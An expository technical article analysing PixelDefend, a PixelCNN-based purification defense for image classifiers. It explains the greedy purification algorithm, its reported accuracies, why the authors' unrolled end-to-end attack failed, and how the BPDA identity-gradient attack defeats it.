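A small radius is meant to keep the change imperceptible, so the correct label stays the same. Raising the image's probability is meant to help the classifier, which was trained on probable images. Clean images should stay probable after purification, so PixelDefend can purify every input without first detecting which ones an attacker has altered.

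If the radius is at least as large as the attack budget, the clean photograph is one of the candidates. But nothing in the problem favors it over the others, many of which may be more probable. PixelDefend measures the radius from the attacked image because it has no access to the clean one, so with an attack budget of 8 and a radius of 16, a purified value can end up 24 away from its value in the clean photograph.

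### Why PixelDefend does not find the exact optimum

Song and colleagues call the exact problem intractable but do not prove it. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that finding the most probable sequence is NP-hard for autoregressive models in general. These models, which include PixelCNN, predict each element of a sequence from the earlier ones. NP-hard means that a fast method that always worked would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

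The proof uses one of those problems, SAT, which is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the m variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Pachet and Roy construct a model that first generates m random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, the sequence ends. Otherwise the model adds one more symbol, chosen from two equally likely options. A sequence that satisfies the formula therefore has probability 2^−m, and any other has half that. Finding the most probable sequence shows whether the formula has a solution. Finding that sequence is still NP-hard if the sequence has a fixed length and each position has its own set of allowed values, and PixelDefend's constraint has this form.

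This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the problem is hard for a particular PixelCNN and photograph. It does rule out the shortcut that works for simpler models. If each pixel depended only on the one before it, an algorithm could find the exact optimum by keeping the best sequence ending in each possible value and extending these sequences one pixel at a time. A PixelCNN's prediction can depend on all the earlier pixels, so in general no such short summary of them is available.

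Song and colleagues first tried L-BFGS-B, a gradient method that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every variable within set bounds. They attacked the first 10 images of the CIFAR-10 test set with FGSM at a budget of 8, then ran L-BFGS-B from 100 random starting points for each image. Most of the 1,000 runs failed, ending with images even less probable than the adversarial ones. Song and colleagues blamed the PixelCNN's "rugged gradient landscape". Testing one optimizer on ten images provides only weak evidence of a general difficulty, and Uesato and colleagues later got gradient descent to work with a continuous output like that of PixelCNN++.

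### The greedy algorithm

PixelDefend instead settles one value at a time, in the order in which the PixelCNN predicts them. This is greedy decoding, a standard way of producing a sequence from an autoregressive model by always taking the most probable next element. Algorithm 1 in Song and colleagues' work adds only a limit on the values it may take:

1. Copy the input X into a working image X*.
2. Go through the rows from top to bottom, the pixels of each row from left to right, and the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn. Carry out steps 3 to 6 for each value.
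3. Read the value x at this position in the input X.
4. Set the allowed range R to run from max(x − ε_defend, 0) to min(x + ε_defend, 255).
5. Run the PixelCNN on X* to get the probabilities of all 256 values at this position.
6. Write the most probable value in R into X*.

PixelDefend takes the range of allowed values for each choice from the input image, which keeps the total change within the radius. It then computes the probabilities from the working image. By the time it reaches a position, it has purified everything earlier in the order, and the PixelCNN's masks block everything later, so each prediction depends only on purified values. The attacked pixels still influence the result because they determine the range for every choice.

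Suppose a red value in the input is 120. With a radius of 16, the allowed range is 104 to 136. If the PixelCNN's most probable value is 131, that value is in the range, and PixelDefend writes 131. If the most probable value is 150, and the probability rises steadily toward it, the best allowed value is 136, at the edge of the range. (If the probabilities have several peaks, the best allowed value could also lie inside the range.)

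Whether this repairs the pixel depends on its value in the original photograph, which PixelDefend does not have. If the clean value was 128 and an attacker lowered it by 8 to 120, a purified value of 131 is closer to the original, 3 away instead of 8. If the clean value was 112 and the attacker raised it by 8 to 120, a purified value of 136 is 24 away from the original, which is the worst case mentioned above.

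Setting the radius to 0 returns the input unchanged. Setting it to 255 lets any pixel take any value, so every input produces the same image. At radii in between, PixelDefend generates a new image that must stay close to the input. It uses no random numbers, so the same input always gives the same output.

PixelDefend picks the most probable value in the allowed range, however far it is from the original, so it will change a value by 16 for a tiny gain in probability. It also changes clean images. The PixelCNN averages 3.0 bits per dimension on clean test images, which means it gives their actual values a geometric mean probability of about 1/8. The actual value often isn't the most probable one, and PixelDefend replaces it whenever a more probable value is in range. This removes detail that can't be predicted from the surrounding pixels, which includes most of an adversarial change but also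 some of the texture in an ordinary photograph.

### What greedy choices miss

Greedy decoding does not solve the original problem, even for two pixels. Suppose the first pixel has two allowed values, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The most probable second value has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and gets a pair with probability 0.30, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36.

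| First value | Its probability | Best second value | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (greedy choice) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The greedy method takes A and ends with 0.30, although 0.36 was available. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of text generation, describes the same weakness. A less probable first choice can lead to a better sequence, but greedy decoding never revises earlier choices.

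In this example, if the input had already been the image with probability 0.36, PixelDefend would have replaced it with the one at 0.30. Purifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 steps, and each step finds the most probable value at its own position but also changes the context for every later prediction. Purification is therefore not guaranteed to make an image more probable overall.

In practice, the greedy method usually raises an image's probability. On the ten FGSM images, it did so much more reliably than L-BFGS-B, though the purified images were still less probable than the clean ones. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8, so the clean images were within the search radius of 16, and the greedy method did not find the most probable image within it.

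Song and colleagues also ran their p-value test on purified images from all five attacks. The p-values moved closer to uniform, and purified DeepFool and CW images were barely distinguishable from ordinary ones. This confirms that the greedy search works, but it is weak evidence that the images are clean. PixelDefend had just optimized the probability that the test measures, so the classifier's accuracy is a more independent check.

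### Speed

As written, Algorithm 1 runs the PixelCNN 3,072 times for each CIFAR-10 image. Most of that work is redundant, because a simple implementation recomputes the network's intermediate results for earlier values at every step, even though those results don't change once the values are fixed. In *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*, Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017) store these results and compute only what the newest value adds. Each layer keeps only the few rows its convolution window still needs and discards the oldest row when a new one is complete.

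Generating 16 images with the standard PixelCNN++ code took more than 11 minutes on a Tesla K40 graphics card. Caching made generation up to 183 times faster, with the largest gains for large batches. Song and colleagues used caching to purify 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on a newer TITAN Xp card. At that rate, the 10,000 test images take about 46 minutes for each attack and budget. That is workable for an experiment but slow for a deployed classifier. Song and colleagues suggested that a separate network might learn to purify images directly.

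The cost also matters to an attacker. An attack on the complete system has to run the purifier again for every image it tries.

### Choosing the radius

The radius must be large enough to undo the attack but small enough to preserve what the image shows. Song and colleagues chose a value meant to overestimate the attack budget while keeping accuracy on clean images high, though for CIFAR-10 the radius of 16 only equals the largest budget they tested. PixelDefend therefore needs a guess about the attack's size, but no information about the attack method.

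They warn that with a very large radius, purification would turn every image into the "mode image", the single most probable image under the model, and the classifier would mislabel most inputs. (The greedy method would produce one fixed image, though not necessarily the true mode.) Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, later gave an idea of what a mode image looks like by steering image generators toward their most probable outputs. A model trained on CIFAR-10 produced blurry images, much less detailed than its usual ones. Models trained on larger photographs also produced cartoon-like drawings, although their training data contained no cartoons. In their tests, blurring photographs of faces always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further.

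They used diffusion models, so the finding may not hold for a PixelCNN, but it agrees with the high likelihoods Serrà and colleagues measured for single-color images under PixelCNN++.

### Adaptive PixelDefend

Clean images lose detail to purification and gain nothing from it. Adaptive PixelDefend tries to avoid this by choosing the radius according to how probable the input already is. Song and colleagues implemented a simple version with one threshold τ, in bits per dimension:

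$$\epsilon_{\text{defend}}(X) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{BPD}(X) < \tau \\ 16 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper says that the radius becomes zero "if the input image probability is below a threshold value". Taken literally, this would leave suspicious images alone and alter ordinary ones, the opposite of the aim stated one sentence earlier. The wording may come from the appendix, which gives the thresholds in bits per dimension. A low number on that scale means a probable image, so "below" is correct for bits per dimension but not for probability. The workshop version that Song and colleagues presented in 2017 has the same sentence.

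PixelDefend chose the threshold τ on validation data, and describes it as the lowest value that did not worsen the result against the strongest attack. "Lowest" makes sense only if τ is a probability. In bits per dimension, a lower threshold sends more images through purification, so anyone reimplementing the method in those units should use the *highest* threshold that does not worsen the result.

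For CIFAR-10, τ is 3.2 and clean test images average 3.0, so a typical clean image passes through unchanged. For Fashion MNIST, the other test set, τ is 1.8 and clean images average 2.7, so PixelDefend still purifies a typical clean image. Song and colleagues concede that the adaptive version is not strictly independent of the attack, because the threshold depends on which attacks the validation data include.

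The threshold also lets an attacker bypass the purifier. Uesato and colleagues' attack on the detector produced adversarial examples to which their PixelCNN assigned higher probability than the clean photographs. If a photograph starts below 3.2 bits per dimension and the attack lowers that number further, adaptive PixelDefend sets the radius to zero and passes the adversarial image to the classifier unchanged.

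A similar idea has reappeared in purifiers based on diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that one fixed amount of noise was too little for some images and too much for others. In one example, the classifier mistook a dog for a frog after purification at the usual noise level, but labeled it correctly at a lower one. Their method estimates how far each image is from the clean data using the length of the gradient of its log-probability, and adds more noise to images that are further away, so the choice is graded rather than all-or-nothing as in PixelDefend.

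### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues tested each defense against all five attacks and also reported its accuracy under the "strongest attack", the lowest of the five results. The table gives this lowest accuracy, in percent, for the three attack budgets. VGG is a second classifier, with 16 layers.

| Defense | Clean images | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no defense | 92 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
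| ResNet, PGD adversarial training | 87 | 74 | 32 | 6 |
| ResNet, PixelDefend | 85 | 71 | 46 | 24 |
| VGG, PixelDefend | 82 | 80 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet, FGSM adversarial training and adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 81 | 70 | 56 |

PixelDefend raises the ordinary ResNet's accuracy on attacked images from 7% to 71% at the smallest attack budget and from 0% to 46% at a budget of 8. It also lowers accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 85%, which nearly doubles the error rate. If every mistake counts equally, PixelDefend is worth using at a budget of 8 only when more than about 13% of inputs are attacks. That threshold is lower if mistakes on attacked images do more damage, as they may in a security system.

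With PixelDefend, the ordinary ResNet's accuracy falls from 71% to 24% as the attack budget grows. At a budget of 2, it does slightly worse than PGD adversarial training. Song and colleagues kept the radius at 16 throughout to show that PixelDefend is insensitive to the attack budget, but this shows only that the radius did not need adjusting.

Small differences in the table mean little. Song and colleagues list three accuracies for the ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend on clean images, one for each attack budget: 85%, 85% and 88%. These should be identical, because the attack budget doesn't affect clean images and the radius did not change. They may come from different samples of test images, in which case gaps of two or three points could be chance.

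The main result in the abstract is an increase in accuracy from 32% to 70% against the strongest attack at a budget of 8. The 32% is for a ResNet with PGD adversarial training and no purifier, while the 70% is for a different ResNet, trained on FGSM examples, with adaptive PixelDefend in front of it. The increase is therefore the gain over the best competing defense, not the effect of adding PixelDefend to a given classifier.

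The 32% is also low for PGD adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% at the same budget, under a longer attack. They trained at a budget of 8 throughout, whereas Song and colleagues drew the training budget at random for each example, averaging about 6. PixelDefend's 46% on an ordinary ResNet is no better than the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues reported.

### Results by attack

The accuracies under individual attacks show where the gains come from. These are for the ResNet at a budget of 8, in percent:

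| Defense | Noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Feature squeezing | 82 | 20 | 0 | 75 | 78 |
| PixelDefend | 83 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 88 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM adversarial training and PixelDefend | 86 | 68 | 69 | 85 | 84 |

Feature squeezing alters the input much more crudely. In these experiments it reduced the number of color levels to 32 and then replaced each value with the median of a 2×2 neighborhood. It matches PixelDefend on CW images and comes close on DeepFool images, but almost any change to the image can undo those two attacks, so the high scores against them are not evidence that the PixelCNN is useful. The PGD and FGSM results are better evidence. PixelDefend reaches 46% against both attacks, while feature squeezing reaches 0% against PGD and 20% against FGSM.

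Combining adversarial training with purification gives higher accuracy against PGD than using either alone. The FGSM-trained ResNet scores 7% without PixelDefend, the ordinary ResNet scores 46% with it, and the FGSM-trained ResNet scores 69% with it. Song and colleagues suggest that purification leaves some of the adversarial change in the image, and that an adversarially trained network tolerates what is left better. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

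Adding PixelDefend to the ResNet adversarially trained on FGSM lowers its accuracy on FGSM images from 91% to 68%. Without PixelDefend, that network labels FGSM images as accurately as clean ones but fails on all other gradient attacks, so it has probably learned to classify images with the specific pattern FGSM leaves. PixelDefend removes part of that pattern and adds changes of its own, which the network did not encounter in training.

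The adaptive version barely changes accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10. It mainly helps on clean images, where the FGSM-trained ResNet's accuracy rises from 88% to 90%. But its accuracy falls from 85% to 81% on DeepFool images and from 84% to 80% on CW images. These attacks change images only slightly, so some presumably stay below the threshold and are not purified.

VGG does better with PixelDefend than the ResNet does, although it is less accurate on clean images. It is also somewhat harder to attack without a defense. Under PGD at a budget of 2, for example, it keeps 44% accuracy, compared with 10% for the ResNet. Song and colleagues attribute this to dropout, a training method that disables random units. The purifier works with any classifier, but PixelDefend's accuracy depends a good deal on which one is used.

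### Accuracy on Fashion MNIST

Fashion MNIST images have 28×28 pixels with one gray value each, or 784 values. Song and colleagues used attack budgets of 8 and 25 and a radius of 32. Again the figures are percentages under the strongest attack:

| Defense | Clean images | Budget 8 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no defense | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, PGD adversarial training | 91–92 | 76 | 63 |
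| ResNet, PixelDefend | 88 | 83 | 74 |
| VGG, PixelDefend | 89 | 85 | 82 |
| ResNet, FGSM adversarial training and PixelDefend | 89–90 | 85 | 76 |
| ResNet, FGSM adversarial training and adaptive PixelDefend | 91 | 85 | 84 |

PixelDefend works better on Fashion MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Even at an attack budget of 25, the ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend is 74% accurate, compared with 88% on clean images. The abstract reports a rise from 63% to 84% on Fashion MNIST, comparing the same two kinds of system as in its CIFAR-10 result.

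The 84% is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The adaptive version differs from plain PixelDefend only in leaving some images unpurified. Without purification, the FGSM-trained ResNet labels 0% of PGD images correctly at a budget of 25, so leaving such images alone cannot raise its accuracy. Yet its accuracy under PGD rises from 76% with plain PixelDefend to 84% with the adaptive version. Something else must differ between the two rows, possibly the network itself, since Song and colleagues used two settings for adversarial training on Fashion MNIST. Plain PixelDefend's 76% is still well above the 63% of PGD adversarial training.

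### The attacks ignored the purifier

All these accuracies were measured under attacks on the classifier alone. The attacker has the classifier's weights but does not use the PixelCNN or check whether the change survives purification.

The defense works against an attacker of that kind, and Uesato and colleagues confirmed this with a different implementation, which combined a pretrained PixelCNN with gradient-based purification at the same radius. They measured 75% accuracy on FGSM images with a budget of 8, higher than any of Song and colleagues' own PixelDefend results for FGSM at that budget.

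The "strongest attack" column gives the lowest of five accuracies, each averaged over all the test images. Even within this limited test, that figure can overstate accuracy against an attacker who tries all five methods on each image and keeps whichever one succeeds. For example, the ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend scores 46% under both FGSM and PGD. If the two methods fail on different images, an attacker who tries both will leave fewer than 46% of the images correctly labeled.

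An attacker who also targets the purifier has a much larger advantage. Song and colleagues tried one such end-to-end attack, which failed. Athalye and colleagues later used an end-to-end attack with about the same budget to reduce the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend to 9%. They quote the 46% as PixelDefend's claimed accuracy for that system.

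## Why the authors' own end-to-end attack failed

An end-to-end attack needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image that enters the purifier. PixelDefend's purifier is a loop that sets the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image one after another, so Song and colleagues unrolled it into one very deep network, writing out each pass as its own block of layers that feeds the next. They put the classifier at the end of this network and ran PGD on the combination.

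The authors found that the gradients vanished and that the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. Producing 100 images took about 10 hours on one TITAN Xp graphics card. At that rate, the full test set would take nearly six weeks.

Song and colleagues blamed the failure on the depth of the unrolled network. Depth can ruin a gradient, but so can the way PixelDefend chooses each value, even in a purifier with a single step.

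### The argmax

PixelDefend sets each value with an argmax, which picks the option with the highest probability. The red value in the earlier example is 120 in the input and may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The table shows what happens when the input changes slightly while all earlier values stay the same. In the last column, the PixelCNN gives 137 a probability of 0.10, 108 a probability of 0.08, and every other value less than 0.05.

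| Input | Allowed range | Output, peak at 131 | Output, peak at 150 | Output, peaks at 108 and 137 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 103–135 | 131 | 135 | 108 |
| 120 | 104–136 | 131 | 136 | 108 |
| 121 | 105–137 | 131 | 137 | 137 |
| 122 | 106–138 | 131 | 138 | 137 |

With the peak at 131, any input from 115 to 147 gives an output of 131, so the slope is zero. With the peak at 150, the best allowed value is the top of the range, so the output moves one for one with the input. With two peaks, the output jumps by 29 when the input rises from 120 to 121, because 137 comes into range.

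If the probabilities have a single peak at m, and the range does not run into 0 or 255, the rule is

$$x^* = \min\big(\max(m,\, x - 16),\; x + 16\big)$$

The slope is 0 when m is less than 16 away from x, and 1 when m is further away. An attacker who starts from 120 with a budget of 8 can choose any input from 112 to 128. Those 17 inputs produce only four outputs (128 to 131) if m is 131, but 17 different outputs if m is 150.

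The earlier pixels also matter, because they determine the probabilities. Suppose the PixelCNN rates 108 as slightly more likely than 130, and both are in range. A small change to an earlier pixel has no effect on the choice until it makes 130 more likely, and then the output jumps by 22. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it is zero on either side of the switch and doesn't indicate that a jump is near, even though an attacker wants to cause such jumps.

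Software that computes gradients automatically does worse still. A program that picks an entry from a list of 256 has no derivative to pass back, even in the case where the output does follow the input one for one. To get a differentiable version, one has to replace the choice with something smooth. A common replacement is a weighted average of the allowed values:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_{z \in R} z\, p(z)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{z \in R} p(z)^{1/\tau}}$$

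Here R is the allowed range, p(z) is the PixelCNN's probability for the value z, and τ is a temperature (not the threshold of adaptive PixelDefend). As τ approaches zero, the average approaches the argmax, and its slope again becomes zero almost everywhere. A higher τ gives a more useful slope, but the purifier then differs from the one that uses the argmax. If p has equal peaks at 108 and 130, for example, the average can land near 119, to which the PixelCNN may assign low probability. Song and colleagues describe their unrolled purifier as differentiable but do not say how they replaced the argmax.

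### The depth

The chain rule obtains the gradient of a sequence of steps by multiplying their Jacobians. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output of a step changes with each of its inputs. Let X⁽ᵗ⁾ be the working image after t steps. Then

$$\frac{\partial X^{(3072)}}{\partial X^{(0)}} = J_{3072}\, J_{3071} \cdots J_2\, J_1, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial X^{(t)}}{\partial X^{(t-1)}}$$

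Products this long are unstable. If each of the 3,072 steps shrank the gradient by 1%, it would end up at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size. If each step enlarged it by 1%, it would end up about 2 × 10¹³ times larger. Athalye and colleagues list vanishing and exploding gradients as one of three ways a defense can obfuscate its gradients, and note that they often occur when a defense feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. They put PixelDefend in this category. Its argmax would also fit another of their categories, "shattered" gradients, which are missing or incorrect because an operation is not differentiable.

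The 1% figures are a simplification because they treat the purifier as a plain chain. Each step rewrites one value and passes on the other 3,071 unchanged. Later pixels depend directly on earlier ones, and the classifier receives every purified value directly, so a change to the first pixel reaches the classifier by many routes. Some go through thousands of later pixels, but others are short, including one that skips them all, and the short routes avoid the problems caused by depth.

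A more exact statement is possible. Since the PixelCNN's predictions use only purified values, an input value xᵢ affects the purifier only through the allowed range for its own position. With x*ᵢ for the purified value there, the gradient splits into two factors:

$$\frac{dL}{dx_i} = \frac{\partial x^*_i}{\partial x_i}\, S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^*_i} + \sum_{j > i} \frac{\partial x^*_j}{\partial x^*_i}\, S_j$$

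Sᵢ is the total effect of the purified value on the loss, combining its direct effect on the classifier with its effects through later pixels. The depth problem affects only Sᵢ. The pixel's gradient is Sᵢ multiplied by the slope from the table, so if that slope is zero, the gradient is zero even when Sᵢ is well-behaved.

As a toy case, suppose that raising any purified value by one unit directly changes every later value by c units, and that all values have the same direct effect d on the loss. The first value's total effect Sᵢ is then d(1 + c)^3071, which explodes for c = 0.01 and vanishes for c = −0.01. Depth has this effect on gradients only if the argmax has been smoothed. With a true argmax, small changes to earlier pixels do not alter the choice, so c is zero except where the choice switches, and Sᵢ is just d.

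Neighboring values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, so many of the real couplings should be positive. A smoothed purifier might therefore have exploding gradients more often than vanishing ones. This guess comes from a toy model, but it is a reason to look again at what Song and colleagues observed.

### Why the images did not change

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so Song and colleagues' version moves each pixel value by a full unit whether the gradient there is 10 or 10⁻¹⁴. Even a tiny gradient would have changed the images, though perhaps in useless directions. If an image came back unchanged, the gradient was almost certainly exactly zero at every pixel value and every step.

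Depth alone could reduce the gradient to zero, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. An average loss of 3.3% per step over 3,072 steps would be enough. A flaw in the smoothing could also be responsible. If the differentiable version averaged over the allowed values but still set the limits of their range with ordinary comparisons, the gradient would be exactly zero for every pixel, because the input enters only through that range. Song and colleagues do not give enough detail to tell which happened.

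Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about the defense. An attack that returns its starting image only tests the system on clean photographs, and the ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend labels about 85% of those correctly.

The other results also contained a warning sign. PGD against the classifier alone, ignoring the purifier, had lowered the same system's accuracy to 46%. An end-to-end attacker knows everything the simpler attacker knows and more, so a working end-to-end attack should do at least as well. Similarly, Athalye and colleagues treat it as a sign of obfuscated gradients when attacks without access to a model's internals beat attacks with access. They also recommend testing an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image, since it should then be able to fool any classifier. An attack whose gradient is always zero would fail that test, which would have shown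 that the attack was at fault.

### The three arguments

Song and colleagues did not rely on this experiment alone. They offered three pieces of what they called empirical evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are "hard to find in general":

- Their unrolled attack failed because of vanishing gradients, and it was very slow.
- Gradient methods could not solve the purifier's own optimization problem, which should make gradient attacks especially difficult.
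- They had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so a change that makes an image more probable should have little to do with a change that makes the classifier mislabel it.

The general claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's own accuracy figures. An attack that ignored the purifier had already found adversarial examples against the full system for at least 39% of the test images (the difference between 85% and 46%). The open questions were whether such examples also existed for the other images, and how much better an attacker who accounted for the purifier would do.

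The failed attack shows at most that one method of computing the gradient does not work. Establishing robustness requires showing that no permitted change to the image leads to a wrong label, and a search that finds nothing shows this only if it is exhaustive. With up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, an exhaustive search is infeasible. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

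The computing time is a better argument in practice than in principle. Six weeks is an obstacle for a researcher evaluating the whole test set, but someone trying to fool a deployed system may need only one image, which takes six minutes. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness. In their example, if two equally robust defenses take ten seconds and one second to attack, the extra time does not make the first more robust. The time also depends on the method of attack, so an approximation to the gradient that is faster to compute would remove much of this obstacle without any change to the defense.

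The argument about the rugged likelihood surface rests on the L-BFGS-B experiment, which tested the purifier's task of finding a probable image near the input. An attacker instead has to find an input whose purified version the classifier mislabels. The attacker never has to maximize the likelihood, because PixelDefend's greedy algorithm does that.

The two tasks are still related, because if the PixelCNN's predictions change abruptly with the earlier pixels, so will the purifier's output, and gradients will be a poor guide to it. So the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that an attack following the exact gradient through the PixelCNN may have trouble. This conclusion does not apply to attacks that avoid that gradient. Athalye and colleagues replaced it with a simple substitute, and Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients.

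Song and colleagues argue that the attack is hard because the classifier and the PixelCNN were trained separately, so the direction that fools the classifier is unrelated to the direction that makes the image more probable. They present this as empirical evidence but report no measurement of how the two directions are related. The premise is reasonable enough, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because unrelated goals are easy to pursue together. In 3,072 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018 in size. A step halfway between two perpendicular directions makes about 71% as much progress along each as a step of the same length devoted to one of them. The attacker would be in trouble if the two goals conflicted, so that every change that fools the classifier also makes the image less probable, but independent training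 gives no reason to expect such a conflict.

Uesato and colleagues' attack on the detector is direct evidence against such a conflict, since it produced images that fooled the classifier and had higher probabilities than the original photographs. But those images did not have to fool the classifier after purification, so the result does not rule out a conflict in the full system.

The argument also fits poorly with the reasoning behind PixelDefend. Song and colleagues explain the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers by the training images those classifiers share, which implies that separately trained networks can have weaknesses in common. The PixelCNN and the classifier also learned from the same training set. Their weaknesses may well differ more than those of two classifiers do, because the PixelCNN is a density model, but separate parameters alone don't guarantee this.

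At best, the argument supports the claim that purification often removes adversarial changes made without regard to the PixelCNN, and the accuracy figures had already shown that.

### The invitation and the code

Song and colleagues did not claim to have proved anything. They promised to release their code and wrote that they "look forward to any possible attack from the community". The 2017 workshop version contains the same experiment, three arguments and invitation. Athalye and colleagues later wrote that Song and colleagues had dismissed the possibility of end-to-end attacks, which is a little harsh because Song and colleagues had tried one and invited others.

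When Athalye and colleagues wrote their 2018 analysis of nine defenses, four had complete source code available. PixelDefend was not one of them, so they built their own version. Song and colleagues eventually released a repository whose first commit is dated February 6, 2020, although they may have shared code elsewhere before then.

PixelDefend's instructions cover the five attacks on the ResNet and VGG classifiers but no end-to-end attack. To test purification, a user trains the PixelCNN and the classifier, attacks the classifier, saves the resulting images, and then purifies them. Anyone who follows these steps will repeat the original attacks on the classifier alone.

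## The attack that replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity

Song and colleagues' end-to-end attack depended on a gradient computed through all 3,072 steps of the purifier. Athalye and colleagues avoided that computation by running PixelDefend normally on an image, then computing the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. With a budget of 8, the attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind PixelDefend to 9%.

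### Obfuscated gradients

Earlier work used the term gradient masking for any defense that lacks useful gradients for making adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients when the design of the defense causes the masking, rather than the network learning misleading gradients during training. In both cases, attacks that follow the gradient fail even though adversarial examples exist, so another search method may find them.

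They distinguish three types: shattered gradients and vanishing or exploding gradients, both described above, and stochastic gradients, which come from randomness in the defense. A gradient computed for one random draw may be inaccurate for the next.

Athalye and colleagues classed PixelDefend as a defense that relies on vanishing and exploding gradients, which they usually attack by reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack can then search over z and ignore g. There is no obvious h for a PixelCNN, because it generates an image through thousands of discrete choices. For PixelDefend, they instead used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which they had developed for shattered gradients. BPDA also suits the argmax, which has no useful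 derivative regardless of the network's depth.

### Deriving the attack

Let L(z, y) be the classifier's loss on an image z with true label y. The deployed system purifies x first, so its loss is L(g(x), y), and by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_z L(z, y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The last factor involves only the classifier and is easy to compute. The difficulty is J_g, the Jacobian of the whole purifier.

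A purifier has to preserve what the picture shows, so its output must stay close to its input. If g(x) ≈ x, one can try replacing J_g with the Jacobian of the function that returns x itself, which is the identity matrix. This leaves

$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(z, y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

In other words, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the unpurified one. Combined with PGD, the attack on a clean image x₀ runs as follows:

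1. Set x to x₀.
2. Run the real purifier to get z = g(x).
3. Run the classifier on z. If the label is wrong, x is an adversarial example for the full system.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of L(z, y) with respect to z.
5. Add α times the sign of that gradient to x, where α is the step size.
6. Move any value of x that is more than ε_attack from x₀ back to that limit, keep all values between 0 and 255, and return to step 2.

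The identity is the simplest choice. In general, BPDA runs any part of a network without a usable gradient forward unchanged, and computes gradients using the derivative of a similar, differentiable function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville proposed the same trick for training networks in 2013 and called it the straight-through estimator.

The attack never unrolls the purifier, so each iteration requires only one purification and one ordinary gradient of the classifier. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations across their study, depending on the defense. Song and colleagues purified 3.6 images per second. At that speed, 100 iterations take about 28 seconds per image, compared with six minutes for the unrolled attack, and the full test set would take a little over three days instead of nearly six weeks.

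### A one-dimensional example

A purifier for a single pixel value shows how a gradient that is wrong at almost every point can still lead to an adversarial example. Let

$$g(x) = 4 \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/4)$$

with halves rounded up. This purifier moves every value to the nearest multiple of 4. Its graph is a staircase, with slope zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it has no slope at all.

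Suppose the clean value is 117, the budget is 8, and the classifier gives the wrong label to any value above 120. Its loss rises steadily with the value. The true gradient of the combined system at 117 is zero, so ordinary PGD returns 117, just as Song and colleagues' attack returned its starting images. With the identity gradient and a step size of 1, the attack proceeds like this:

| Step | Attacked value x | Purified value g(x) | Label of x without purifier | Label after purification |
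|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 116 | correct | correct |
| 1 | 118 | 120 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 119 | 120 | correct | correct |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | correct | correct |
| 4 | 121 | 120 | wrong | correct |
| 5 | 122 | 124 | wrong | wrong |

Steps 2 to 4 move x to the edge of the stair without changing the purified value, and step 5 moves it past the edge. The total change is 5, well within the budget.

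The identity's slope of 1 is wrong at every point on the staircase but right on average, since g rises by 4 whenever x rises by 4. More generally, if a purifier never moves a value by more than r, then raising the input by h changes the output by at least h − 2r and at most h + 2r. Its average slope over that distance therefore lies between

$$1 - \frac{2r}{h} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \frac{2r}{h}$$

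For the staircase, r is 2. A budget of 8 allows values from 8 below the clean value to 8 above it, so h is 16 over the whole range, and the average slope must lie between 0.75 and 1.25.

### Why the real purifier stays in the forward pass

An attacker could also replace the purifier with the identity in both the forward and backward passes. The attack would then compute the classifier's loss and gradient at x instead of at g(x), so it would attack only the classifier. In the example, an attack that stops at its first success would stop at 121, and the purifier would undo it by returning 120. An attacker who keeps g in the forward pass can see that 121 is not enough.

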